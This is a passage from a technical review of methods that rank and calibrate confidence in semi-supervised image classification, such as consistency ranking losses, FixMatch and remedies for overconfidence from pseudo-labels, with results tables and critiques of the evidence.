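Training can widen the gap by raising the first image's confidence or lowering the second's. A small change in the predicted class's logit changes its probability $\kappa$ by $\kappa(1-\kappa)$ times as much. That factor is 0.0475 at 0.95 and 0.09 at 0.90, so the gradient that lowers the second image's logit is about twice as large as the one that raises the first's. This helps in an overconfident model, where most confidences are high and many should come down.

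The full objective has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{corr}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{cons}}$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, and $L_{\text{corr}}$ is the correctness ranking loss. These two use only labelled images, while $L_{\text{cons}}$ uses both labelled and unlabelled images. Both weights are 0.5 for classification, and $\lambda_2$ is 0.15 for segmentation.

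The procedure keeps a count of correct predictions for each labelled image and a count of unchanged predictions for every image, which it updates as training proceeds. Each training step then works as follows:

1. It draws 64 labelled and 128 unlabelled images and looks up their counts.
2. It rescales the consistencies of the labelled images so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, and does the same separately for the unlabelled images. It also rescales the correctness frequencies.
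3. It runs the network on all 192 images and takes the largest softmax probability of each as its confidence.
4. It pairs each labelled image with the next labelled one and each unlabelled image with the next unlabelled one, and computes the ranking losses on these pairs.
5. It adds the classification loss and updates the weights.

The two groups need separate rescaling because labelled images tend to have higher consistency. Suppose the labelled consistencies in a batch run from 0.95 to 1.00 and the unlabelled ones from 0.60 to 0.98. If the two groups were rescaled together, the labelled images would all lie between 0.875 and 1, so the loss would hardly separate them. Rescaling each group separately spreads its values over the whole range from 0 to 1.

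Rescaling also makes an image's target depend on the other images in its batch, because the least consistent image in each group gets a target of 0 even if its predicted class changed only a few times. With ten classes, the largest softmax probability lies between 0.1 and 1, so two confidences can differ by at most 0.9. A pair with targets of 0 and 1 therefore always has a loss of at least 0.1.

The consistency loss raises the probability of the predicted class on the more consistent of two unlabelled images, much as a pseudo-label would, and lowers it on the other. The loss doesn't use either image's true class, so it would raise the model's confidence on image D from the previous section, a dog classified as a cat in all ten epochs, along with its confidence in stable correct predictions.

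### What the theorem guarantees

Li and colleagues prove that a low consistency loss keeps the confidence ranking close to the consistency ranking. For $m$ images classified by the same model, their Theorem 1 states

$$\bigl|\text{AURC}(c) - \text{AURC}(\kappa)\bigr| \le \frac{L_{\text{cons}}}{m\,\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest difference in consistency within certain pairs of one right and one wrong prediction that are neighbours in the consistency ranking.

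The proof compares the two orderings at each level of coverage. Where the accepted predictions include the same number of correct ones under both orderings, the selective risks are equal. Elsewhere the risks differ by at most 1, so the difference in AURC is at most the share of levels at which these counts differ. The rest of the proof links these levels to pairs of predictions that the confidence score and consistency rank in opposite orders. Each such pair adds at least its difference in consistency to the loss, so if the loss is small, there can be only a few such pairs.

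The theorem bounds the gap between a score's AURC and the AURC of ranking by training consistency, which can be far from the AURC of a perfect ranking. A score that matches the consistency ranking exactly satisfies the theorem but still ranks wrong predictions that stayed the same during training among the most confident.

Even as a bound on that distance, it is usually too loose to mean anything. Take 300 epochs, 1,000 images and an average loss of just 0.001 per pair. There are 499,500 pairs, so $L_{\text{cons}}$ is 499.5. Consistency moves in steps of 1/299, so $\delta$ can be as small as that. The bound is then

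$$\frac{499.5}{1000 \times \frac{1}{299}} \approx 149$$

although two AURCs can never differ by more than 1. To guarantee a difference below 0.01, the average pair loss would have to be under 0.00000007. The bound also gets looser with more images, because the number of pairs grows faster than $m$. And since 1,000 images share only 300 possible consistency values, some must tie. If a right and a wrong prediction tie at a position that enters $\delta$, then $\delta$ is zero and there is no bound at all.

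Training also does not minimise the quantity in the theorem, because it uses rescaled consistencies and only 192 of the 18,336 pairs in each batch. The theorem covers only images that have a consistency, so it does not apply to new images.

For a more direct measurement, Li and colleagues repeated the previous section's consistency test, which used 10,000 CIFAR-10 labels, with the new loss. On the same scale, the E-AURC of softmax fell from 29.1 to 19.4, while that of consistency hardly changed, from 17.6 to 17.2. The gap between the two shrank by about four fifths, even with so few pairs per batch.

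### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The main experiments use new test images. Li and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, five times for each setting. Each cell below gives the results for ordinary softmax training, the correctness loss alone and the full method, in that order.

| Data | Labels | Accuracy (%) | E-AURC | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
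| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 71.7 / 71.8 / 75.5 | 0.065 / 0.062 / 0.049 | 20.2 / 13.2 / 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 79.5 / 80.7 / 81.8 | 0.038 / 0.032 / 0.027 | 14.7 / 9.1 / 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 84.9 / 85.6 / 86.0 | 0.025 / 0.021 / 0.018 | 11.0 / 5.7 / 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 94.1 / 94.0 / 94.2 | 0.007 / 0.004 / 0.004 | 4.5 / 1.2 / 0.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,500 | 29.2 / 28.7 / 36.5 | 0.159 / 0.153 / 0.133 | 31.9 / 29.0 / 27.6 |
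| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 42.5 / 43.7 / 48.2 | 0.133 / 0.123 / 0.100 | 32.7 / 29.5 / 18.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 54.6 / 56.3 / 59.0 | 0.091 / 0.083 / 0.070 | 24.3 / 20.7 / 14.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 75.3 / 76.8 / 78.0 | 0.039 / 0.033 / 0.029 | 12.7 / 8.6 / 7.9 |

With 2,500 labels on CIFAR-10, the correctness loss barely improved the ranking, which confirms that it needs more labelled images. The full method cut E-AURC by a quarter, partly because accuracy rose. On CIFAR-10, E-AURC fell from 27% to 23% of the value for a random ordering, and on CIFAR-100 it fell from 44% to 36%.

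The change in calibration on CIFAR-10 is much larger. ECE fell from 71% of the error rate to 24%, far more than fewer mistakes alone would explain. On CIFAR-100 with the same number of labels, ECE was still 27.6%, and it fell only from 45% of the error rate to 43%. The ranking losses can reduce overconfidence, but they don't guarantee good calibration because nothing in them ties the average confidence to the accuracy. If every confidence were 0.2 too high, the gaps between them would be unchanged, and so would the consistency loss.

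With all 50,000 labels, most of the advantage on CIFAR-10 disappears. Both ranking losses had an E-AURC of about 0.0042, and dropout did slightly better at 0.0038. On CIFAR-100 the full method still had the best ranking, but dropout was better calibrated, with an ECE of 5.6% against 7.9%. Most of the full-label baseline figures match those of Moon and colleagues exactly, so they evidently come from the earlier paper. Small differences from them could therefore reflect changes in the code or the training.

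In the last row of the table, all labels are in use and no unlabelled images remain, yet accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 1.2 points higher with the extra loss term than with the correctness loss alone, and E-AURC was about a tenth lower. Either the extra term helps by limiting the network's confidence in general, or the two training runs differed in some other way. Either way, some of the gain with few labels may also come from something other than information in the unlabelled images.

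### Skin lesions, tissue slides and unfamiliar images

The segmentation results give cleaner evidence about ranking because the methods hardly differ in accuracy. Li and colleagues used ISIC 2017, a public set of skin-lesion photographs with 2,000 training, 150 validation and 600 test images. The table gives E-AURC over pixels.

| Labelled images | Softmax | Checkpoint average | Correctness loss | Full method |
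|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| 250 | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| 500 | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| 2,000 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.009 |

With 250 labelled images, the overlap between predicted and true outlines was 0.82 for both softmax and the full method, but the full method's E-AURC was 61% lower. The full method ranked pixels better with 125 labelled images than ordinary training did with 2,000. It also cut ECE by about half at every label count. With all 2,000 labels, the correctness loss ranked pixels better than the full method, but by less than the variation between runs.

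How the final model was chosen could affect these results. In the paper's public code, TopoXLab's *consistency-ranking-loss*, the instructions for evaluating the segmentation model use a file named as the best checkpoint, with no explanation of how it was chosen. If the choice used the 150 labelled validation images, the model with 125 training labels relied on 275 labels in total, more than twice as many as the table indicates.

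Choosing checkpoints on the test set is a wider problem in the field. Li and Qin (2026), in *Are We Overconfident in Models and Results for Semi-Supervised 3D Medical Image Segmentation?*, object that some studies do this because their benchmarks have no validation set, and that later papers then have to do the same to keep up. They recommend doing five runs with different random seeds and reporting both the best and the last checkpoint.

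On the lung cancer slides from the previous section, with 120 labels, the full method had an AURC of 0.344 and an error rate of 0.373, so its ranking was little better than random. The method was still the best of the nine tested, but dropout was close behind and the test set is small. Calibration improved more clearly, with an ECE of 6.4% compared with 13.8% for softmax.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the model is less confident on images unlike those it learned from. They trained on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 labels and mixed in CIFAR-100 images, which belong to none of the ten classes. The model was more confident on a random CIFAR-10 image than on a random CIFAR-100 image 75.1% of the time with ordinary training, 76.2% with the correctness loss and 78.6% with the full method, compared with 50% for guessing.

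### Which parts of the loss matter

The following versions all used 5,000 CIFAR-10 labels.

| Version | Accuracy | E-AURC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 79.5% | 0.038 | 14.7% |
| Correctness loss only | 80.7% | 0.032 | 9.1% |
| Consistency loss only | 81.6% | 0.029 | 5.4% |
| Both losses | 81.8% | 0.027 | 5.3% |
| Both, rescaled together | 81.2% | 0.029 | 9.3% |
| Point-wise loss | 80.3% | 0.056 | 3.3% |

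The consistency loss alone provides most of the benefit, and adding correctness improves the ranking a little further. Rescaling labelled and unlabelled consistencies together removes much of the calibration gain.

For the last row of the table, Li and colleagues replaced the ranking loss with one that pulls each confidence towards the image's consistency value. This version had the lowest ECE in the table but was the worst at finding mistakes, and it ranked images less well than ordinary softmax. Anyone choosing a loss by ECE alone would have picked it. Li and colleagues attribute the poor result to the different scales of consistency and probability, which may explain the ranking but does not easily explain the low ECE.

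For segmentation, they also varied the weight of the consistency loss. The results changed little, and the chosen value of 0.15 did best.

### Active learning

A better ranking should help choose which images to label next. Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a smaller network, ResNet18. Each run started with 1,000 labels and added 1,000 more every 200 epochs, reaching 10,000 in the tenth stage. They compared their method with the correctness loss, dropout, the entropy of ordinary softmax outputs, random choice, and core-set selection, which picks images that represent the whole collection.

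The full method's average accuracy over five runs was higher at most stages on both datasets, with a clearer lead on CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues conclude that it picks more useful images. However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of choosing images from the effect of the training that follows. The consistency loss raises accuracy (by almost four points in the running example) even when every method has the same number of randomly chosen labels. At the first stage, no method has chosen any images yet, so any lead there must come from training or chance.

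A fairer test would train the same ordinary network separately on the images each method selects. Without this test, the results support using the whole procedure in active learning but provide little evidence about whether its confidence scores help select better images to label.

### What the comparison leaves out

The baselines in these experiments did not use the unlabelled images, but they passed through the labelled ones about as many times as the full method did. The pseudo-code suggests that an epoch of the full method is one pass through the unlabelled images. If so, 300 epochs with 2,500 labels include about 2,850 passes through the labelled set, compared with 2,700 for the baselines. The full method made about twice as many weight updates, roughly 111,000 compared with 53,000, because its batches contained fewer labelled images.

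Li and colleagues tested no pseudo-labelling method, which is the more serious omission. Other researchers' FixMatch results on CIFAR-100 with 2,500 labels allow a rough comparison.

| Method | Error rate | ECE | ECE ÷ error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking method (Li and colleagues) | 63.5% | 27.6% | 43% |
| FixMatch (Rahman and colleagues) | 29.9% | 21.2% | 71% |

FixMatch was more overconfident relative to its error rate, but it made fewer than half as many errors and had a lower ECE. The networks and augmentation differ, so pseudo-labels don't account for the whole gap.

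The contrast is even greater on CIFAR-10. With 2,500 labels, the full ranking method had an AURC of 0.082, which means an average error rate of 8.2% across all levels of coverage. Sohn and colleagues reported that FixMatch, with a tenth as many labels, had an error rate of 5.1% when classifying every image. Even if FixMatch's confidence ranked the images at random, its expected AURC would be 0.051, which is still lower. The ranking loss is therefore not a substitute for pseudo-labels for someone who has unlabelled images and wants few unnoticed mistakes.

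The ranking loss could be a useful addition to methods such as FixMatch, but pseudo-labels may weaken consistency as a signal, and the two losses would conflict. FixMatch raises the confidence of every image that passes its threshold and whose predictions agree, while the ranking loss lowers the confidence of one image in each pair whose confidence gap is too small. Whether the combination would keep FixMatch's accuracy and improve how it ranks its predictions is an open question.

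### Replication and later work

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication. Part of the work should be repeatable, since TopoXLab gives instructions for the skin-lesion experiment and for CIFAR-10 with each of the three small label counts. The instructions do not cover CIFAR-100, the tissue slides or active learning.

The closest successor, from the same group, is *Calibrating Uncertainty for Semi-Supervised Crowd Counting* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023). It trains a network to mark each person in a photograph of a crowd, with a second output that estimates the network's uncertainty about each small patch of the image. Predictions for patches with low uncertainty are used as pseudo-labels. The method still uses ranking, but the target comes from labelled patches instead of from consistency.

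For each labelled patch, the method matches predicted points to true ones, adds up the distances, and charges a fixed penalty for every point left over. It divides by the larger of the two point counts and averages the result over epochs, as correctness frequency does for classes. If $a_i$ is this average after rescaling and $u_i$ the predicted uncertainty, the loss is

$$\sum_{a_i > a_j} |a_i - a_j|\,\log_2\left(1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}\right)$$

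For two patches whose errors differ by 0.5, the loss is 0.5 if their uncertainties are equal and 0.09 if the patch with the larger error has an uncertainty 2 higher. Unlike the earlier loss, this one does not require the difference in uncertainty to match the difference in error, so the two quantities can be on different scales.

The method returns to labels because models can agree on a mistake in a difficult part of a crowd, and that mistake then enters training as a confident pseudo-label. Each labeled image also provides more training data for ranking in crowd counting than in classification, because one photograph can contain hundreds of marked people and supply many patches to rank, while a CIFAR-10 image has only one label.

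Outside the group, *VCC-INFUSE* (2024) chooses pseudo-labels using a score that combines three measures of prediction stability with the ordinary softmax confidence. It includes softmax confidence because stability alone would overrate some hard images, whose predictions are stable but have low confidence. It does not train the model's own confidence to follow a ranking.

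## Changing the training loss so that pseudo-labels inflate confidence less

Users of FixMatch and similar methods will want to reduce the model's overconfidence without losing accuracy. Rescaling the confidence scores after training solves only part of the problem, because the model has already learned from wrong pseudo-labels that were accepted because of its inflated confidence. *CaliMatch* (2025), a method for unlabelled sets that contain unknown classes, shows that if the calibration error is at most $\eta$, a fraction of at least $\tau - \eta$ of the pseudo-labels accepted at a threshold $\tau$ are correct. With a threshold of 0.95 and an error of 0.05, at least 90% of them would be correct.

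Most remedies change the loss so that, beyond some point, larger logits no longer lower it.

### Label smoothing and mixup

Two of the remedies come from supervised training. Label smoothing takes a small share $\alpha$ of the target probability from the labelled class and spreads it equally over all $K$ classes. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and ten classes, the target is 0.91 for the labelled class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the model predicts these probabilities, which happens when the labelled class's logit exceeds each of the others by $\ln 91$, or about 4.5, and the loss rises if the gap grows beyond that.

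Mixup trains on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde x = \gamma x_i + (1-\gamma)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \gamma y_i + (1-\gamma)y_j$$

When mixup blends 70% of a cat image with 30% of a dog image, the target is 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", so the loss is lowest when the "cat" logit exceeds the "dog" logit by only 0.85. *On Mixup Training* (2019), which used only true labels, found that mixup and label smoothing both generally reduced overconfidence and that mixup usually worked better.

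Mixup is riskier with pseudo-labels. Rahman and colleagues kept FixMatch's ratio of seven unlabelled images to every labelled one, so a random pair from the combined pool contains two pseudo-labelled images about 77% of the time. If 13% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, about a quarter of those pairs have at least one wrong label.

### Penalizing large logit gaps

Mishra and colleagues leave the pseudo-labels as they are and add a penalty to the loss. Write $l_{i,k}$ for the logit of class $k$ on image $i$, $m$ for a margin chosen in advance and $A$ for the unlabelled images on which the weak and strong views agree. The penalty is

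$$\lambda \sum_{i \in A}\sum_k \max\left(0,\ \max_j l_{i,j} - l_{i,k} - m\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets its weight. It is zero as long as the top logit leads every other logit by no more than $m$.

Suppose there are three classes, the margin is 10 and the logits are 14, 3 and 1. The top logit exceeds the others by 11 and 13, which is 1 and 3 more than the margin, so the penalty is $4\lambda$. The penalty pushes the top logit down with strength $2\lambda$ and each of the others up with strength $\lambda$. The pseudo-label loss still pushes the top logit up, but only with strength $1-p$, here about 0.00002, so even a small $\lambda$ stops the gap from growing. With logits of 9, 3 and 1, the penalty would be zero because both gaps are smaller than the margin.

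The penalty applies only to agreeing images, which cause the min-entropy problem. Mishra and colleagues argue that applying it to disagreeing images would interfere with the correction from the weak view. Their results support this for FlexMatch and FreeMatch. With 200 CIFAR-100 labels, extending the penalty to all unlabelled images raised FreeMatch's error rate from 21.4% to 27.4% and its ECE from 14.9% to 20.9%. Contrary to the paper's summary, the same change improved FixMatch, lowering its error rate from 27.6% to 25.7% and its ECE from 21.6% to 19.3%.

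Each cell in the next table gives the result without the penalty on agreeing images, followed by the result with it. The networks are small pretrained vision transformers, and the figures are averages over three runs.

| Data | Labels | FixMatch error (%) | FixMatch ECE (%) | FreeMatch error (%) | FreeMatch ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 31.3 → 27.6 | 27.8 → 21.6 | 23.9 → 21.4 | 18.3 → 14.9 |
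| CIFAR-100 | 400 | 19.4 → 18.5 | 13.5 → 12.1 | 16.2 → 16.1 | 11.6 → 10.4 |
| EuroSAT | 20 | 11.9 → 7.2 | 8.4 → 4.7 | 4.7 → 4.3 | 3.5 → 2.8 |
| EuroSAT | 40 | 6.6 → 5.0 | 4.7 → 3.8 | 4.5 → 3.5 | 3.2 → 2.6 |
| STL-10 | 40 | 16.1 → 17.6 | 10.3 → 7.8 | 14.9 → 13.2 | 10.5 → 3.7 |
| STL-10 | 100 | 8.1 → 8.0 | 5.8 → 5.6 | 8.8 → 8.6 | 5.2 → 3.5 |

When the FlexMatch results are included, ECE fell in all 18 comparisons and the error rate fell in 16. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, but nearly all are improvements. On a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes, both measures improved in all nine comparisons with no adjustment to the margin.

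Much of the gain in ECE comes from accuracy. With 200 CIFAR-100 labels, FixMatch's accuracy rose by 3.7 points, while its implied average confidence (accuracy plus ECE) fell by only 2.5 points, from 96.5% to 94.0%. The margin of 10 explains why confidence stayed high. The most confident prediction that avoids the penalty has every other logit exactly $m$ below the top one, which gives a confidence of

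$$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-m}}$$

For 100 classes and a margin of 10, this is 0.9955. The penalty therefore prevents extreme confidence but still allows a model to assign more than 99% confidence to a wrong prediction.

A smaller margin would lower confidence more, but it can keep too many predictions below a fixed threshold. On CIFAR-100, a margin below about 7.5 would hold confidence under 0.95, so few images would pass FixMatch's threshold. FreeMatch can use smaller margins because it adjusts its threshold. On STL-10, FreeMatch worked best with margins of 4 and 6, which correspond to confidence limits of 0.86 and 0.98.

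The largest improvement in the table is doubtful. With 40 STL-10 labels, FreeMatch's ECE fell from 10.5% to 3.7%, but its adaptive ECE, which uses bins with equal numbers of predictions, fell only from 9.4% to 8.4%. The two measures are nearly equal in most of Mishra and colleagues' other results. They also give the standard deviation of the 3.7% figure as 0.9 points in one table and 5.6 in another.

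Mishra and colleagues mostly used a margin of 10, or 8 for EuroSAT, and tuned it only in a few STL-10 settings. They report results from the best checkpoint of each run. A user with 40 labels could not choose a margin or a checkpoint that precisely.

### CalibrateMix

CalibrateMix keeps mixup but controls which images it blends. Rahman and colleagues never blend two pseudo-labelled images, and they combine an image that seems easy for the model with one that seems hard. After a warm-up of about 100 epochs, each training step works as follows:

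1. The model assigns pseudo-labels to the unlabelled images from their weak views.
2. The procedure updates each image's margin history. For an unlabelled image this is the average pseudo-margin, and for a labelled one it is the same quantity computed with the true label.
3. It splits the labelled images at their median margin into an easy and a hard half, and does the same with the unlabelled images.
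4. It pairs each easy labelled image with a hard unlabelled one, and each hard labelled image with an easy unlabelled one. It picks the partner at random from the 5% of candidates least similar to the labelled image.
5. It blends the images and their labels, and adds the classification loss on the blends to the usual labelled and pseudo-label losses.

For example, suppose the procedure blends 40% of a labelled cat with 60% of an unlabelled image that the model takes for a ship. The target is then 0.4 for "cat" and 0.6 for "ship". If the second image really shows a truck, the blend still teaches the wrong class, but less strongly than an ordinary pseudo-label would, and the 40% from the cat is certainly right. (Rahman and colleagues set the mixing coefficient to 0.4 but also describe it as random, so 0.4 may be a parameter of its distribution.)

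The ordinary pseudo-label loss still applies and raises confidence. The blends counteract this, and they also include pseudo-labels that FixMatch's threshold would reject.

CalibrateMix worked best with a moderate number of labels. On CIFAR-100 with 25 labels per class, it cut FixMatch's ECE from 21.2% to 12.7% and its error rate from 29.9% to 28.3%. Most of the ECE improvement came from lower confidence, as the implied average confidence fell from 91% to 84%. With four labels per class, ECE fell only from 35.9% to 35.4%. One likely reason is that mistakes reinforced during training can also have large margins. The model misclassifies 44% of images in this setting, so the "easy" half probably contains many misclassified images.

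The gains on larger datasets were modest. With a tenth of ImageNet's labels, ECE fell from 9.4% to 8.5% for FixMatch and from 9.9% to 7.6% for SoftMatch, with almost no change in classification error. On WebVision, a large set of photographs collected from the web, FixMatch's ECE fell from 12.5% to 10.4%.

Rahman and colleagues also varied the procedure with SoftMatch and four labels per class.

| Version | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 ECE | STL-10 error | STL-10 ECE |
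|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftMatch | 37.1% | 26.4% | 20.9% | 13.2% |
| CalibrateMix | 36.7% | 23.1% | 15.2% | 12.4% |
| Without choosing dissimilar partners | 37.1% | 23.3% | 15.7% | 16.8% |
| Also blending within each group | 41.5% | 30.6% | 19.7% | 16.7% |
| Also blending within each group, no warm-up | 87.0% | 16.5% | 23.4% | 18.8% |

Blending within the labelled and unlabelled groups raised both measures on both datasets, which supports the rule against blending two pseudo-labels. But no version paired labelled with unlabelled images while ignoring their margins, so the experiment does not show how much sorting images into easy and hard contributes. A model can also have a low ECE and still be inaccurate. The one in the last row had the lowest ECE in the table on CIFAR-100 but was wrong on 87% of images.

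### A Bayesian last layer

Loh and colleagues change how the model produces pseudo-labels. Their classifier learns a normal distribution, instead of a single value, for each weight in its last layer. The rest of the network is unchanged. An extra loss term keeps the learned distributions close to a standard normal distribution.

To label an image, the procedure draws $M$ sets of last-layer weights, computes the softmax probabilities $q^{(m)}$ for each set, and takes

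$$\hat q = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} q^{(m)}, \qquad \sigma_c^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(q_c^{(m)} - \hat q_c\right)^2$$

where $c$ is the most probable class under the average $\hat q$. The average supplies the pseudo-label. The spread $\sigma_c$ replaces the confidence threshold, and on CIFAR-100 the method trains on roughly the 75% of images with the smallest spread. Loh and colleagues used 50 sets of weights. Because only the last layer has to run 50 times, training took just 2% to 5% longer.

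The table gives their results on CIFAR-100, each without and then with the Bayesian layer.

| Labels | FixMatch accuracy (%) | FixMatch ECE (%) | UDA accuracy (%) | UDA ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 56.4 → 59.0 | 36.6 → 33.1 | 44.0 → 59.7 | 49.1 → 31.0 |
| 4,000 | 74.2 → 74.8 | 18.3 → 17.1 | 72.9 → 75.3 | 18.5 → 16.7 |
| 10,000 | 78.1 → 78.1 | 14.7 → 13.9 | 77.3 → 78.3 | 15.3 → 13.6 |

The method helps most where confirmation bias is worst. With 400 labels, it prevented the late drop in UDA's accuracy described earlier. FixMatch gained much less. Its ECE fell only from 84% to 81% of its error rate, so it remained nearly as overconfident for its accuracy.

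The UDA comparison includes a second change. UDA sharpens its pseudo-labels by raising each probability to the power $1/t$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. The original uses $t = 0.4$, which turns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 into 0.89 and 0.11. Loh and colleagues used $t = 0.9$ with the Bayesian layer, which gives 0.72 and 0.28, a target that rewards large logits much less. They separated the effects with 4,000 labels by adding one change at a time:

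| Version of UDA | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.9% | 18.5% |
| Averaging over sampled weights | 73.0% | 18.4% |
| Averaging and softer pseudo-labels | 74.5% | 17.0% |
| Averaging, softer pseudo-labels and selection by spread | 75.3% | 16.7% |

Softer pseudo-labels brought the largest gain, and averaging alone had almost no effect. UDA users could try reducing the sharpening first, which requires no new layer, although Loh and colleagues did not test that change by itself.

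The Bayesian layer also helped less in PAWS, a method that trains on all unlabelled images instead of selecting some. The later version of the work, *Mitigating Confirmation Bias in Semi-supervised Learning via Efficient Bayesian Model Averaging* (2023), compares the layer in PAWS with averaging all the network's weights over the later part of training. With 4,000 CIFAR-100 labels, the Bayesian layer raised accuracy from 71.5% to 72.5% and lowered ECE only from 23.2% to 22.8%. Weight averaging reached 74.5% accuracy and an ECE of 19.3%. It took about 18% longer per epoch but needed far fewer epochs.

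### MixConf

MixConf changes the labels that mixup gives to blended images. Ishii (2021), in *Semi-supervised learning by selective training with pseudo labels via confidence estimation*, points out that an image made of 70% cat and 30% dog need not have a 70% chance of being a cat. MixConf therefore uses separate proportions for the image, $\lambda_a$, and the label, $\lambda_b$. It estimates the class probabilities from how close the blend lies to each of the two originals. With a bell-shaped (Gaussian) measure of closeness of width $\sigma$, the formula simplifies to

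$$\lambda_b = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(\dfrac{1-2\lambda_a}{2\sigma^2}\right)}$$

Ishii found that $\sigma = 0.4$ worked best in almost all settings. At this value, a blend with 70% cat has a target of 0.78 for "cat", and an unblended cat has a target of 0.96, so MixConf also smooths the labels of almost pure images. The estimate is crude because it uses only two images and gives zero probability to every class other than theirs.

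The evidence on calibration comes from networks that Ishii trained only on labelled images, using subsets of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of clothing photographs. Ordinary mixup lowered ECE, but ECE still rose as the training set shrank. The Gaussian version of MixConf had a lower ECE than mixup in every case. Ishii chose the kernel width using 500 extra labelled images, which is more labelled images than some semi-supervised projects have in total.

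Ishii reports only error rates for the semi-supervised experiments. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the full method's error rate was 7.1%, compared with 7.7% when ordinary mixup replaced MixConf. FixMatch made fewer errors with a quarter as many labels, so MixConf would be more useful as an addition to a stronger method. However, its effect on calibration in such a method is unknown.

### Which remedy to try

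Rahman and colleagues compared CalibrateMix with random mixup and label smoothing. The table gives ECE in per cent.

| Method and data | Labels per class | Unmodified | Random mixup | Label smoothing | CalibrateMix | CalibrateMix with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch, CIFAR-100 | 4 | 35.9 | 38.1 | 34.1 | 35.4 | 31.7 |
| FixMatch, CIFAR-100 | 25 | 21.2 | 14.8 | 17.4 | 12.7 | 12.9 |
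| FixMatch, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 15.7 | 8.7 | 7.6 | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| FixMatch, STL-10 | 4 | 32.7 | 35.6 | 33.0 | 29.9 | 29.6 |
| SoftMatch, CIFAR-100 | 4 | 26.4 | 26.7 | 20.9 | 23.1 | 16.3 |
| SoftMatch, CIFAR-100 | 25 | 19.6 | 14.1 | 7.9 | 13.9 | 6.3 |
| SoftMatch, STL-10 | 4 | 13.2 | 21.7 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 8.1 |
| SoftMatch, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| SoftMatch, CIFAR-10 | 400 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 7.0 | 1.4 | 6.5 |

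Random mixup is a reasonable choice with 25 or more labels per class. On CIFAR-100, FixMatch with random mixup had an error rate of 27.2% at 25 labels per class and 20.8% at 100, compared with 28.3% and 22.3% with CalibrateMix. With four labels per class, however, random mixup raised FixMatch's error rate from 44.5% to 50.5%, probably because too many of the blended pseudo-labels were wrong.

Label smoothing takes the least work and was the best single remedy for SoftMatch on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 it more than doubled SoftMatch's ECE. With 400 labels per class, the smoothed model was wrong on 4.5% of images but had an ECE of 7.0%, so it must have been underconfident on many images. This is consistent with smoothing, which trains the model towards a confidence of 0.91, below its accuracy of 95.5%. FixMatch with the same smoothing had an ECE of only 2.7%, and the reason for the difference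 is unclear.

Smoothing can also fail on harder data. When Mishra and colleagues applied it to the agreeing images in FreeMatch, with 200 CIFAR-100 labels, ECE rose from 18.3% to 23.6% and the error rate rose from 23.9% to 29.1%. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the model already classifies confidently, did about as badly.

For networks trained from scratch, CalibrateMix lowered ECE the most consistently. It did so in 28 of 30 comparisons on the small datasets, though often only slightly, and adding label smoothing usually helped further on CIFAR-100. It takes more work than the other remedies because it has to store a margin history for every image.

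The logit penalty has the best evidence for pretrained networks. Mishra and colleagues compared it with the Bayesian layer in FixMatch on CIFAR-100. The penalty gave an ECE of 21.6% with 200 labels and 12.1% with 400, while the Bayesian layer gave 25.0% and 16.8%. The penalty also gave slightly higher accuracy. But Mishra and colleagues found the Bayesian layer difficult to tune, so the comparison may understate how well it can perform. Rahman and colleagues did not test CalibrateMix against the penalty.

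### Lower ECE does not mean better ranking

The semi-supervised experiments with these remedies report error rates and usually ECE, but not AURC, so they don't show whether the model became better at giving its wrong predictions lower confidence than its right ones. Results from fully supervised training give reason to doubt that it did. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that many popular calibration methods, including mixup and label smoothing, often made it harder to separate right predictions from wrong ones. These methods can match average confidence to accuracy by lowering confidence on right and wrong predictions alike.

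Label smoothing can even lower confidence more on the right predictions. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, traced this to the gradient. If a prediction has a probability $e$ of being wrong, smoothing adds a downward push on its top logit with an average strength of

$$\alpha\left(1 - e - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and ten classes, the push is 0.09 for a prediction that is certainly right and 0.04 for one that is wrong half the time. In the ImageNet experiments, label smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when the model classified every image. But when at most 1% of accepted predictions could be wrong, models trained with smoothing could accept almost none. Normalizing the logits after training recovered the lost performance.

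This argument does not transfer directly to pseudo-labels. When the two views of an image agree, the pseudo-label matches the model's prediction even if that prediction is wrong, so smoothing equally penalizes correct and incorrect predictions that have the same confidence. The logit penalty could affect the ranking differently, by pushing the most confident predictions towards the same upper limit. The closest semi-supervised evidence comes from the point-wise loss in the previous section, which had the lowest ECE of the versions tested but the worst ranking. Anyone who plans to have a person review the images with the least confident predictions should therefore compare AURC before and after adding one of these remedies.

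## Deciding which pseudo-labels to train on

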